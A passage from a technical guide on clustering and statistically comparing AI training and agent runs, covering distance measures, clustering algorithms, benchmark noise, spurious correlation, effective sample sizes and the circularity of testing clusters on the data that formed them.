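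Splitting the squared distance into parts shows why. For two runs x and y with n steps, means m, standard deviations s and correlation r,

d²/n = (m_x − m_y)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2 s_x s_y (1 − r)

The first part measures the difference in level, the second the difference in the size of the swings, and the third the disagreement in direction. For A and B the parts are 9, 2 and 0, so their distance comes only from level and swing size. For A and C the parts are 0, 0 and 8, so their distance comes entirely from direction.

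Z-normalisation sets every mean to 0 and every standard deviation to 1. Only the third part remains, and its square root is the correlation distance:

√(2(1 − r))

This is 0 for runs that move in perfect proportion, 1.41 for uncorrelated runs and 2 for exact opposites.

| Pair | Euclidean distance, raw values | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.4 | 0 |
| C and D | 7.4 | 0 |
| A and C | 6.3 | 2 |
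| A and D | 11.6 | 2 |
| B and C | 11.6 | 2 |
| B and D | 12.6 | 2 |

Correlation distance groups A with B and C with D, which is right if the question is about direction. But it would also group two unrelated runs that both happened to rise. It also treats opposite runs as being as far apart as possible, which is sometimes wrong. For example, when a system moves traffic from one server to another, the two loads change in opposite directions for the same reason. A distance such as √(1 − r²), which is 0 for both matching and opposite runs, would group those servers together, but it would also group all four example runs together.

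### Allowing for shifts in time

Both distances compare step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2 and so on. Suppose one run scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and another scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Both runs make the same sudden gain, but the second makes it two steps later, so the Euclidean distance between them is 1.41.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) removes this difference by letting one step of a run match several steps of the other, as long as the order stays the same. Let c(i, j) be the squared gap between step i of one run and step j of the other, and let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of matching the first i steps with the first j. Then

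D(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

The three options correspond to moving one step forward in the first run only, in the second only, or in both. The calculation starts with D(1, 1) = c(1, 1) and fills in a table until it reaches the last step of both runs. The DTW distance is the square root of that last entry (some versions use absolute gaps and skip the root). The distance between the two runs with a sudden gain is 0.

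Warping can't turn a rise into a fall. The DTW distance between A and C is 6.3, the same as the Euclidean distance. Between A and B, DTW reduces the distance from 7.4 to 6.1 because it can match values at different steps, such as A's 4 with B's 4. DTW on the raw values therefore pairs A with B, but only by a small margin, so it is still wise to decide about scaling first.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) gives little or no weight to timing and duration. Two servers that failed in the same way at noon and at midnight are at distance zero, so DTW is a poor tool for finding failures that happened together. An agent that runs a failing test once and an agent that runs it fifty times with the same result can also be at distance zero, although the second is stuck in a loop. Analysts often limit how far apart two matched steps may be, which reduces both problems.

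DTW is also slow. Comparing two 1,000-step runs takes a table with a million entries, and 1,000 runs make about 500,000 pairs. In a comparison of clustering methods, *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) left out five of 128 datasets because their series were too long for calculations of this kind.

The k-Shape algorithm allows for time differences more cheaply, by sliding one whole series along the other without stretching either. *Lead-Lag Relationships in Financial Markets* (2026) gives its shape-based distance as

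SBD(X, Y) = 1 − the maximum over all lags τ of (X ⋆ Y)[τ] / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Here (X ⋆ Y)[τ] is the sum of the products of overlapping values after shifting one series by τ steps, and ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ are the lengths of the two series as vectors. The distance lies between 0 and 2. After z-normalisation, it is 0 for A and B but only 0.6 for A and C, because shifting C by four steps lines up its low last value with A's low first value, and no other values overlap. On short series, unrestricted shifting can make opposites look moderately similar.

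### Comparing features instead of curves

Another approach describes each run by summary numbers, called features, such as its mean, slope, variability and largest jump, and compares the runs on those numbers. *Amortized Neural Clustering of Time Series based on Statistical Features* (2026) counts feature-based methods among the most widely used. These methods work on runs of different lengths and are usually fast. *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series* (2026), which covers how supercomputer programs read and write data, describes a common version. The software package tsfresh extracts many features, a selection step keeps the relevant ones, and k-means clusters the result.

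The choice of features can determine the groups in advance, and no algorithm can recover a difference that the features leave out. Runs A, B, C and D have means of 3, 6, 3 and 6 and slopes of 1, 2, −1 and −2. An analyst who uses only the means will group A with C and B with D, while one who uses only the slopes will group A with B and C with D. With both features unscaled, A is again closest to C, at a distance of 2, compared with 3.2 for B.

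### Turning distances into clusters

The k-means algorithm divides the runs into k clusters, with k chosen by the analyst. Its objective is to minimise the sum of squared errors (SSE), the total of the squared distances between each run and the centre of its cluster. It starts with k initial centres, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its runs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

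With k = 2 and the raw values, the best split puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other, with an SSE of 55. Grouping A with C and B with D gives an SSE of 100. A is closer to C than to B, but k-means can still separate the rising pair from the falling pair because the SSE is summed over all four runs, and B and D are very far apart.

However, the algorithm may not find the best split. If A and B are the initial centres, C and D are both closer to A, so A, C and D form one cluster and B is alone. Moving the centres doesn't change these clusters, so the algorithm stops at an SSE of 76.7. Four of the six possible starting pairs end with one run alone. Holder and colleagues recommend choosing the starting points more carefully or restarting several times and keeping the result with the lowest SSE. With ten random restarts, the chance of missing the best split in this example is under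 2%. Holder and colleagues also found that studies of time-series clustering rarely share the same settings for starting and stopping, which makes their results hard to compare.

Using means as cluster centres creates another problem, because a cluster's mean is also an average curve. If the two runs with a sudden gain are in one cluster, their mean is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which has a halfway stage that neither run went through. Some versions of k-means measure distance with DTW but still calculate this ordinary mean. Barycentre averaging suits DTW better, as it averages the steps that the warping has matched. K-medoids avoids the problem by using an actual run as each centre. In k-Shape, the centre is the curve that correlates best with the cluster's members after sliding.

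Hierarchical clustering begins with every run as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen distance gives the final clusters. The analyst has to define the distance between clusters, for example as the smallest, largest or mean distance between their members. Using the smallest distance can join two very different groups through a chain of intermediate runs, while using the largest tends to break up big groups.

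With raw Euclidean distances, A and C merge first, and no later step can separate them. B or D joins them next, so a cut into two clusters leaves three runs together and one alone. With correlation distance, A and B merge at 0, as do C and D, and the two pairs merge at 2, so any cut between 0 and 2 groups the runs by direction.

HDBSCAN looks for regions where runs are densely packed. It first measures the distance from each run to its k-th nearest neighbour, for some small k. It then treats any two runs as at least as far apart as the larger of their neighbour distances, which pushes isolated runs away from everything else. It builds a tree from these adjusted distances, ignores branches below a minimum size, and keeps the clusters that survive over the widest range of cut-offs. It labels the remaining runs as noise. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and odd runs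 aren't forced into a cluster where they don't belong. But HDBSCAN can label a rare behaviour as noise just because too few runs show it. With a minimum cluster size of five, all four example runs would be noise.

Mixture models of trajectories assume that the population consists of several groups, each with its own typical curve, and estimate the curves and the groups' sizes together. The criminologist Daniel Nagin developed the best-known version, group-based trajectory modelling, to study how offending changes with age. In its basic form, the probability of run i's record is

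P(y_i) = Σ_j π_j × Π_t f(y_it | curve j at time t)

where π_j is the share of group j, the sum runs over groups, and the product runs over time steps. The function f gives the probability of an observation at some distance from the group's curve, often a bell curve.

The model gives each run a probability of belonging to each group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, a rising group whose typical curve is halfway between runs A and B, and another whose typical curve is halfway between C and D. Run A's squared distances from the two curves are 13.75 and 73.75. If observations scatter around the curves with a standard deviation of 4, the odds that A belongs to the rising group are e^((73.75 − 13.75)/32), or about 6.5 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. With a standard deviation of 1.66, the value estimated from the four runs, the probability is above 99.9%.

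Such confidence depends on the assumption that, within a group, deviations from the curve are independent from one step to the next. In the example they aren't, since B is above its group's curve at every step and A is always below. If runs differ by lasting amounts like this, the model may fit a smooth spread of runs with extra groups. More flexible versions let each run in a group have its own level or slope.

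### Do newer methods sort series better?

*A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (2022) compared nine distances that allow for stretching in time. With k-means, DTW did worse than plain Euclidean distance, and tuning it brought no advantage. All nine distances did better with k-medoids than with k-means, which fits the problem with ordinary means. Move-split-merge, which measures how much editing it takes to turn one series into the other, did best.

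Paparrizos and Bogireddy (2025), in *Time-Series Clustering*, object that the earlier comparison did not adequately explore the settings of adjustable distances such as DTW. They tested 84 methods on 128 datasets, including deep learning methods and large pre-trained models, and none was significantly better than k-Shape, which was then about ten years old. Paparrizos is one of k-Shape's inventors, so it matters that the code and data are public. Their results also give little support for DTW. K-means with DTW and barycentre averaging was not significantly better than k-means with Euclidean distance, whereas k-Shape was, winning on 86 datasets, tying on 4 and losing on 38.

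The winner, k-Shape, averaged only 0.26 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the known classes perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The test was also easier than real use, because Paparrizos and Bogireddy gave every method the correct number of clusters. The series came from sources such as medical sensors, motion capture and electricity meters, so the results are weak evidence about which method to use for AI runs. They are no evidence about groups that differ in level, because every series was already z-normalised. They do give a reason to try a simple method before an elaborate one. There is also reason to get k-Shape from its inventors, because Paparrizos and Bogireddy found that the version in tslearn, a popular software library, differs from the original. *Fast and Actionable Classification of HPC I/O Time Series* used the tslearn version.

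### From agent logs to sequences

An agent's log is mostly text and actions, so an analyst has to convert it before measuring distances between logs. The simplest conversion is to a list of categories, such as read, edit, test and error. The distance between two logs can be the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. "Read, edit, test" and "read, read, edit, test" differ by one insertion. Unlike DTW, this edit distance grows when an agent repeats itself. *Clustering methods for Categorical Time Series and Sequences* (2025) reviews algorithms for such lists.

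Ayyad, Wang and colleagues keep more of the text in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). They used 31,779 trajectories of coding agents from five frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. One framework logs actions as a flat list and another as a tree, so they first wrote a parser that converts every log to the same format, with the action and the system's response at each step.

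The researchers then removed irrelevant details that could make logs look alike or different. They replaced temporary file names and random seeds with placeholders and deleted text that appears in almost every log. They used a statistical test to find words that were much more common in either successful or failed attempts, and removed those that simply announce the result, such as "passed". They also hid the names of code repositories. Without these last two steps, an algorithm might group logs only by outcome or by project.

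Next, an embedding model turned the text of each step into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A log with T steps becomes a table with T rows. One can keep the whole table or pool it into a list of fixed length. Ayyad and colleagues pool by taking the mean and standard deviation of each column and appending the first, middle and last rows, which gives 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers for a log of any length. If two agents take the same steps in a different order, their pooled lists can differ only in those three rows.

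Cleaning the text removed the obvious clues to whether an attempt had passed, but a simple classifier could still predict the result. Its accuracy on three datasets was 68.9%, 72.8% and 78.3% with the raw text, and 65.7%, 76.2% and 80.3% with the cleaned text. Ayyad and colleagues checked that the classifier no longer relied on words like "passed". They expected it to still work because the cleaned text keeps words about the task, and some tasks are harder than others. A cluster of embeddings may therefore contain similar tasks rather than similar behaviour.

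Their own aim was to pick a small part of a benchmark whose success rate predicts that of the whole. They first grouped tasks by how often the agent had passed them before, then picked the tasks with the most typical trajectories in each group. With 5% or 10% of the tasks, picking by trajectory reduced the average error by 3–11% compared with picking at random within the same groups. Leaving out the grouping by past results raised the error by 30–37%, so past results helped more than the details of the trajectories in estimating the success rate. The test didn't measure how well embeddings separate different behaviours.

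### Looking at the clusters

More than one way of sorting the same series can be right. Holder and colleagues give the example of GunPoint, a dataset of hand positions recorded as two actors, a man and a woman, point either a gun or a finger. One can reasonably sort the recordings by action or by actor, but a perfect sorting by actor scores 50% against the action labels, the same as guessing.

An analyst should therefore plot the members of each cluster as well as its centre, read a few of the logs, and compare the clusters with labels that were not used to calculate the distance, such as server type or task. The number of members in a cluster also matters, as a study of simulated robots and vehicles illustrates.

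*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The researchers used records of an agent's safety tests to train a challenger, ran both from the same starting states, and flagged the states from which the challenger earned more reward. They then grouped the original agent's trajectories from those states using DTW and hierarchical clustering, cutting the tree at 10%, 20% and 30% of the distance at which the last two clusters merged. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

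| Task | Flagged starting states | Clusters at 10% | Clusters at 20% | Clusters at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive an underpowered car up a hill) | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 106 | 100 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

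He and colleagues treat each cluster as a behavioural pattern. MountainCar has three or four clusters at every cut-off, which they attribute to its simple states and few possible actions. Walker2D has hundreds even at the loosest cut-off. The MountainCar result looks reliable, because each cluster has roughly 1,000 trajectories and the number of clusters hardly depends on the cut-off. The Walker2D result is much weaker evidence of distinct behaviours. At the strictest cut-off there are almost as many clusters as trajectories, so nearly every walk counts as its own pattern. At the loosest, a cluster has 3.5 members on average. The agent may walk in hundreds of distinct ways, or its walks may vary continuously without forming groups.

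The cut-offs also aren't comparable across tasks. Each is a percentage of the largest merging distance in its task, so one very unusual trajectory can raise the cut-off and make the others merge into fewer clusters. Hopper goes from 1,030 clusters at the first cut-off to 94 at the second, so any count of the ways it fails depends more on the choice of cut-off than on the robot.

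## When are runs comparable, and when are they independent?

Runs are comparable when they differ only in what the analyst wants to study. The distance between two runs reflects both how the systems behaved and how the records were produced. If half of an agent's runs went through one testing program and half through another, a clustering algorithm may just group the runs by program. Comparable runs can still fail to be independent. If a hundred comparable runs share one faulty grader, they contain less information than a hundred independent runs would.

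### The same test under the same conditions

Two runs of the same benchmark can use different sets of problems. According to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Comparing two models only on the problems that both attempted avoids this uncertainty.

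The harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, matters more. Epoch AI reports that on the same benchmark, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some benchmarks also use a second language model to grade the answers or play a user, and the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on the score.

With open models, a tester must also choose which company's servers to use. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong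 answer, which is not its usual policy. If 5% of questions end in errors, a model that would answer 80% correctly scores 76%. The lower score is useful to a customer of that provider, but it understates the model's ability.

A model's name doesn't identify the version a tester used, either. Providers served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, and Epoch AI notes that providers tend to fix the bugs responsible over time. Two runs of the same model a month apart may therefore differ because the provider fixed a bug in between without changing the model's name.

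Not every change of setting matters. One model's GPQA-Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but runs with identical settings varied by about as much. Small benchmarks make this kind of noise worse, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found for mathematics. AIME 2024, a competition exam often used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

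Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is hard to believe, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. Most of the AIME 2024 values in their final results lie between 3 and 9. Even so, a single run is a poor basis for comparing two models a few points apart, and the researchers recommend at least ten seeds.

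They also ran the same models on five sets of machines, where scores differed by up to 8%. Switching between two testing frameworks made no difference for one model and lowered another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. Each of those two scores comes from three runs of 30 questions, so the gap is 4 answers out of 90. It may be noise, and the sample is too small to show whether the framework matters.

### Matching moments in time

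Runs of the same test still need a common time axis. Suppose two training runs improve in the same way with computation, but one uses twice as much per step. That run will be ahead at step 1,000, but the two will match when compared at equal total computation.

Aligning runs by computation can also hide a shared cause. Suppose that at step 1,000 two runs lower their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and both suddenly improve as a result. The gains coincide when the analyst aligns the runs by step. But if one run uses twice as much computation per step, its gain comes twice as late when plotted against computation, and the runs look unrelated. Aligning by computation is better for deciding which method needs less computation, and aligning by step is better for finding a fault in the schedule.

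A third choice is to measure time in each run from an event, such as the first time an agent runs a test. If we align the ten people who found the sorting rule at different times by their moment of discovery, the average shows the sudden step that each of them took instead of a gradual slope. But this alignment discards how long each person needed to find the rule, and the average leaves out anyone who never finds it.

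Aligning runs by an event can create a pattern out of noise if the analyst picks the event from the curve itself. If you line up many runs of 100 independent random values at each run's highest value, their average will be flat except for a peak about 2.5 standard deviations high at that point. Using an event recorded separately, such as a software update, avoids this. So does finding the event with half of the test items and drawing the curve with the other half, as long as the noise in the two halves is independent.

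### Runs that stop early

Runs rarely have the same length, and the reason a run ended is usually related to how it was going. Developers stop training runs that look hopeless. Agents stop when they treat the task as done or use up their budget. The later parts missing from shorter runs are therefore not a random sample of the later parts of all runs.

Suppose five training runs stay at 70% and five at 30%, and the developer stops the weaker five at step 1,000. The average over the runs still going then jumps from 50% to 70%, though no run has improved. In an agent evaluation the bias may go the other way, because agents that succeed quickly finish first, and an average at step 100 is then taken mostly over agents that are stuck.

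Cutting all runs to the length of the shortest keeps the same runs in the average throughout, but discards any difference that appears later. Another method carries each run's last value forward. This is reasonable for an agent that has finished its task, but it is a guess for a training run stopped at 30%, which might have been about to improve suddenly. An analyst who has recorded why each run stopped can at least treat the two cases differently.

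Limits on the length of an answer raise the same problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to their limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) were almost always wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, the limit cuts off 20 of them, and 60 of the 80 complete answers are correct. The score is 60% if the 20 are counted as wrong and 75% if they are left out. With unlimited length it would be between 60% and 80%, and probably below 75%, because in the study longer answers were more often wrong even when they were complete. The 60% is still the right figure for somebody who will use the model with the same limit.

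### Curves that move together without any link

Once the runs are comparable, an analyst may want to know which ones move together. Correlation, the natural measure, is unreliable for curves that have a trend. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave a famous example. Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, and the correlation between them was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a value by chance were many millions to one.

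Yule considered the correlation "simply sheer nonsense". The test assumes that each year's value is independent of the year before, but both series fell so steadily that each value was largely a repeat of the last one. Training runs have the same problem. Any two loss curves that fall smoothly will have a correlation close to 1, even if the runs have nothing else in common.

The problem is worse in short records. Yule considered two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a very short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. The values furthest from the true correlation of zero are therefore the most common, which is not the case with independent draws.

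Unrelated series can appear related even without a trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 points long. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. A test that should have falsely found a relationship in about 5 pairs found one in 76. When they tried to explain one walk using five others, the test found a relationship in 96 of 100 simulations.

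Many series drift less than a random walk, and for these a correction is available. Let φ and ψ be the lag-one autocorrelations of two unrelated series, meaning the correlation of each value with the one before it. If the autocorrelation fades by the same factor with every further step, chance errors k steps apart have a correlation of (φψ)^k. Adding these up over all distances in both directions gives

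1 + 2(φψ + (φψ)² + …) = (1 + φψ) / (1 − φψ)

The variance of the sample correlation is larger by this factor than it would be for n independent points. The two series are therefore worth only

effective length = n (1 − φψ) / (1 + φψ)

Two series of 200 points, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9, have only as much information about their correlation as 200 × 0.19 / 1.81, or about 21, independent points. The rough 5% threshold for a correlation is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of independent points, so it rises from 0.14 to 0.43. An analyst who kept using 0.14 would conclude that about half of all unrelated pairs of such series were related.

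*Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea of an effective sample size to work by Bartlett in 1935. As the autocorrelation approaches 1, the series becomes essentially a single observation, according to *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022). In the same example, the effective sample size is even smaller for the average of one series over time. The formula in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works out to n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), which is between 10 and 11 points.

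The correction becomes unreliable when the series are short. Granger and Newbold calculated that two unrelated series of 20 points, each with an autocorrelation of 0.9, have an average squared correlation of 0.47. The distribution of correlations no longer has a single peak at zero, so a threshold that assumes a bell curve makes little sense.

### Removing the trend

The simplest remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The changes in a random walk are independent, and when Granger and Newbold tested changes instead of levels, false findings fell from 76 to 8. They warned that differencing does not always work. When they added independent noise to each walk, much as a small benchmark adds noise to the measurement of a model's ability, tests on the changes still produced false findings about twice as often as they should have.

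Differencing can also make groups of runs harder to find. If one group slowly falls behind the rest, each step contains only a tiny part of that difference, while differencing doubles the variance of independent measurement noise. Differencing also doesn't fully remove a curved trend. When two learning curves both flatten out, their changes both shrink, so the changes are correlated. Granger and Newbold suggest analysing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

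Prewhitening is more flexible. The analyst predicts each value in a series from that series' earlier values and keeps only the prediction errors. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) explains that the ordinary test is valid again if the errors of at least one of the two series are independent over time. The effective-length formula gives the same result, because φψ is zero when either autocorrelation is zero.

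Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, apply a similar idea to large sets of economic series. They forecast every series from its own past and look for common movements in the forecast errors, so nobody has to decide which series need differencing. Forecasting two years ahead suits their study of business cycles, but the errors of such long forecasts are autocorrelated, and with short records they can suggest common factors that don't exist.

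When many runs follow the same schedule, an analyst can subtract the mean curve of all the runs and study what remains. This removes a shared trend of any shape, as long as the trend affects every run equally. It also removes the effect of any bug that hit every run equally, so it won't help find such a bug.

Subtracting the mean also creates correlation. At every moment the remainders add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero. For N independent runs with equal variance, let v be the variance of each remainder and c the covariance of each pair. Then

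0 = N v + N(N − 1) c, so c/v = −1/(N − 1)

For 100 runs this correlation is −0.01, which hardly matters. For four runs it is −0.33, and for two it is −1, even if the runs are unrelated.

Subtracting the mean also distorts the remainders when the runs form real groups. If 10 runs rise and 90 stay flat, the mean rises a little. After subtraction, the 90 flat runs appear to fall, and the two groups become exact opposites under correlation distance.

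### How many runs are there really?

Runs can also depend on one another, for example because the same grader marked them or the same outage interrupted them. Suppose each of N runs has a score with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. Their mean has the variance

(1/N²) × (N σ² + N(N − 1) r σ²) = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1) r)

For independent runs it would be σ²/N. The N runs therefore determine the mean only as well as

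effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent runs would. For 1,000 runs with a pairwise correlation of 0.05, this is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Going to 10,000 runs hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. If the system succeeds about half the time, the usual calculation gives the success rate a standard error of 1.6 points. The true one is about 11.

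A correlation of 0.05 is easy to overlook in a single pair of runs, since it is far below the 0.14 threshold even with 200 independent time points. It is much easier to see in the variance of the total. The ratio of that variance to the sum of the individual variances, which is also used to test for compensation between species, equals 1 + (N − 1)r when all variances are equal. The ratio is about 51 in this example and would be 1 if the runs were independent.

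The right value of r depends on the question. If a new grader is drawn for each batch of runs, its strictness is part of the variation between batches, and the formula takes it into account. If one grader marks every run anyone ever makes, its bias never varies, so no correlation reveals it and no number of further runs reduces it. (Deployed systems can share failures for other reasons, and agents can influence one another directly.)

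### Related questions

Items can be related too. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get most of them wrong. For such tests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a standard technique in the social sciences. A cluster here is a set known in advance, such as the questions on one passage, not a group found by an algorithm.

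Write s_i for the score on question i, s̄ for the mean score and n for the number of questions. The squared error becomes

SE² clustered = SE² usual + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same set. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole set, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If questions in a set are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual error remains.

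Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the squared ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Related sets | Usual error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
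|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it estimates the mean score only about as precisely as a set of independent questions a third the size of RACE-H would. In MGSM, each problem has ten versions, and the effective-number formula gives a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

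The method assumes that different sets of questions are independent, so it can only correct for relationships between questions that someone has identified and recorded.

Repeated answers to the same question are also related. If a model answers 30 questions 64 times each, treating the results as 1,920 independent scores overstates how precisely they predict its performance on other questions of the same kind. Miller advises averaging the scores for each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 30 averages. The extra answers still make the score on those 30 questions more precise.

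The software library *evalci* (2026) offers clustered standard errors designed for language-model evaluations. It cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple the standard error, although his threefold figure came from related questions on DROP rather than from repeated samples.

Dependence can also help. Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard, and subtracting their scores question by question cancels that shared difficulty. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference between them. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

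### How much structure appears by chance?

With 100 runs, there are 4,950 pairwise correlations. If the runs are independent and each has 200 independent time points, about 250 of those correlations will still pass the 0.14 threshold by chance. A plot of the correlation matrix will therefore always show some apparent structure.

The eigenvalues of the runs' correlation matrix show how much of the measured correlation to take seriously. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one weighted combination of the runs, with every run scaled to variance 1 and the squared weights adding up to 1. The eigenvalues add up to the number of runs, so their average is 1. If the runs were independent and the record infinitely long, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite record, some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance even when the runs are independent.

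For large matrices of independent values, Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 how far luck can go. With N runs and T time points, the eigenvalues lie between

(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))²

For 100 runs and 200 time points, the limits are 0.09 and 2.91. A component that accounts for 2.9% of the total variance, almost three times an average run's share, can therefore arise by chance when the runs are independent. If every pair of runs had a correlation of 0.05, the equally weighted combination would have a variance of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, well above the upper limit.

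In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues applied the limits to daily price changes of 406 American stocks over 1,309 days. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the upper limit. Its eigenvector weighted all the stocks roughly equally, so it represented the market rising and falling as a whole. Such an eigenvalue is evidence of a common cause, but not of separate groups.

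About 94% of the eigenvalues fitted the pattern expected from noise. Laloux and colleagues got that fit by lowering the variance they attributed to noise from 1 to 0.74. This is reasonable, since real common movements leave less variance to attribute to noise, but it means that part of the agreement comes from the fitting.

The limits assume that all the values are independent, across runs and over time, and have the same distribution. According to *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009), the largest eigenvalue settles at the upper limit only if the values also have a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions with very frequent extremes. In matrices of ordinary size, eigenvalues can fall slightly outside the limits by chance, so an eigenvalue of 3.0 in the example would mean little. If there are more runs than time points, many eigenvalues are zero. By a rule in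 *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices* (2026), a thousand runs with 50 measurements each have at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues.

The assumption of independence over time is the one that AI runs are most likely to break. Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, show that autocorrelation leaves the average eigenvalue at 1 but spreads the others out, with a longer tail of large ones. With T/N = Q and autocorrelation φ, the average squared eigenvalue is

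1 + 1/Q + (2/Q) × φ²/(1 − φ²)

For 100 runs, 200 time points and an autocorrelation of 0.9, the mean squared eigenvalue is 5.76, compared with 1.5 for independent points. The variance of the eigenvalues is the mean square minus 1, so it rises from 0.5 to 4.76. These variances equal 100/200 and 100/21, so the effective length is again 21 time points.

*A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series* (2011) extends the theorem to autocorrelated series, and solving its equation for this case gives an upper limit near 14 instead of 2.91. An analyst who used the standard limit could easily report several common causes in 100 unrelated runs.

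Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the first few principal components of a long random walk with many dimensions contain most of the variance. They applied the same analysis to the parameters of two models during training, and the result resembled a random walk with drift. A few dominant components in raw training curves are therefore weak evidence that the runs share anything beyond a tendency to drift.

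## How can a real group be told from one the algorithm made?

Clusters alone are not evidence of real groups. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) points out that clustering algorithms always output distinct clusters, even when every observation comes from a single population. For example, k-means set to find three clusters returns three, whether the runs form three groups, ten or none. HDBSCAN is a partial exception because it can label every run as noise.

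### Testing clusters on the data that made them

An analyst with two clusters may want to check that they really differ. The usual tool is a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, and a result above about 2 normally counts as significant. Suppose 100 runs have scores from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst splits them at the median. The upper half will average about 0.8 above the overall mean and the lower half about 0.8 below it. Within each half, the standard deviation is about 0.6, so

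t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

According to the usual tables, a t value this large would occur by chance less than once in 10^20 tries, yet there is only one group. More data makes the error worse, because t grows with the square root of the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, t would be about 132.

The t-test assumes that the runs were sorted without looking at their scores, but here they were sorted by score. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, because the analyst uses the same data to define the comparison and to test it. In its example, the average activity of a set of neurons doesn't change after a manipulation, so the researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation. The neurons that started low then seem to have risen, but some of them were low only by chance and would have risen anyway. Wu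 and Lo's difficulty groups carry the same risk. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

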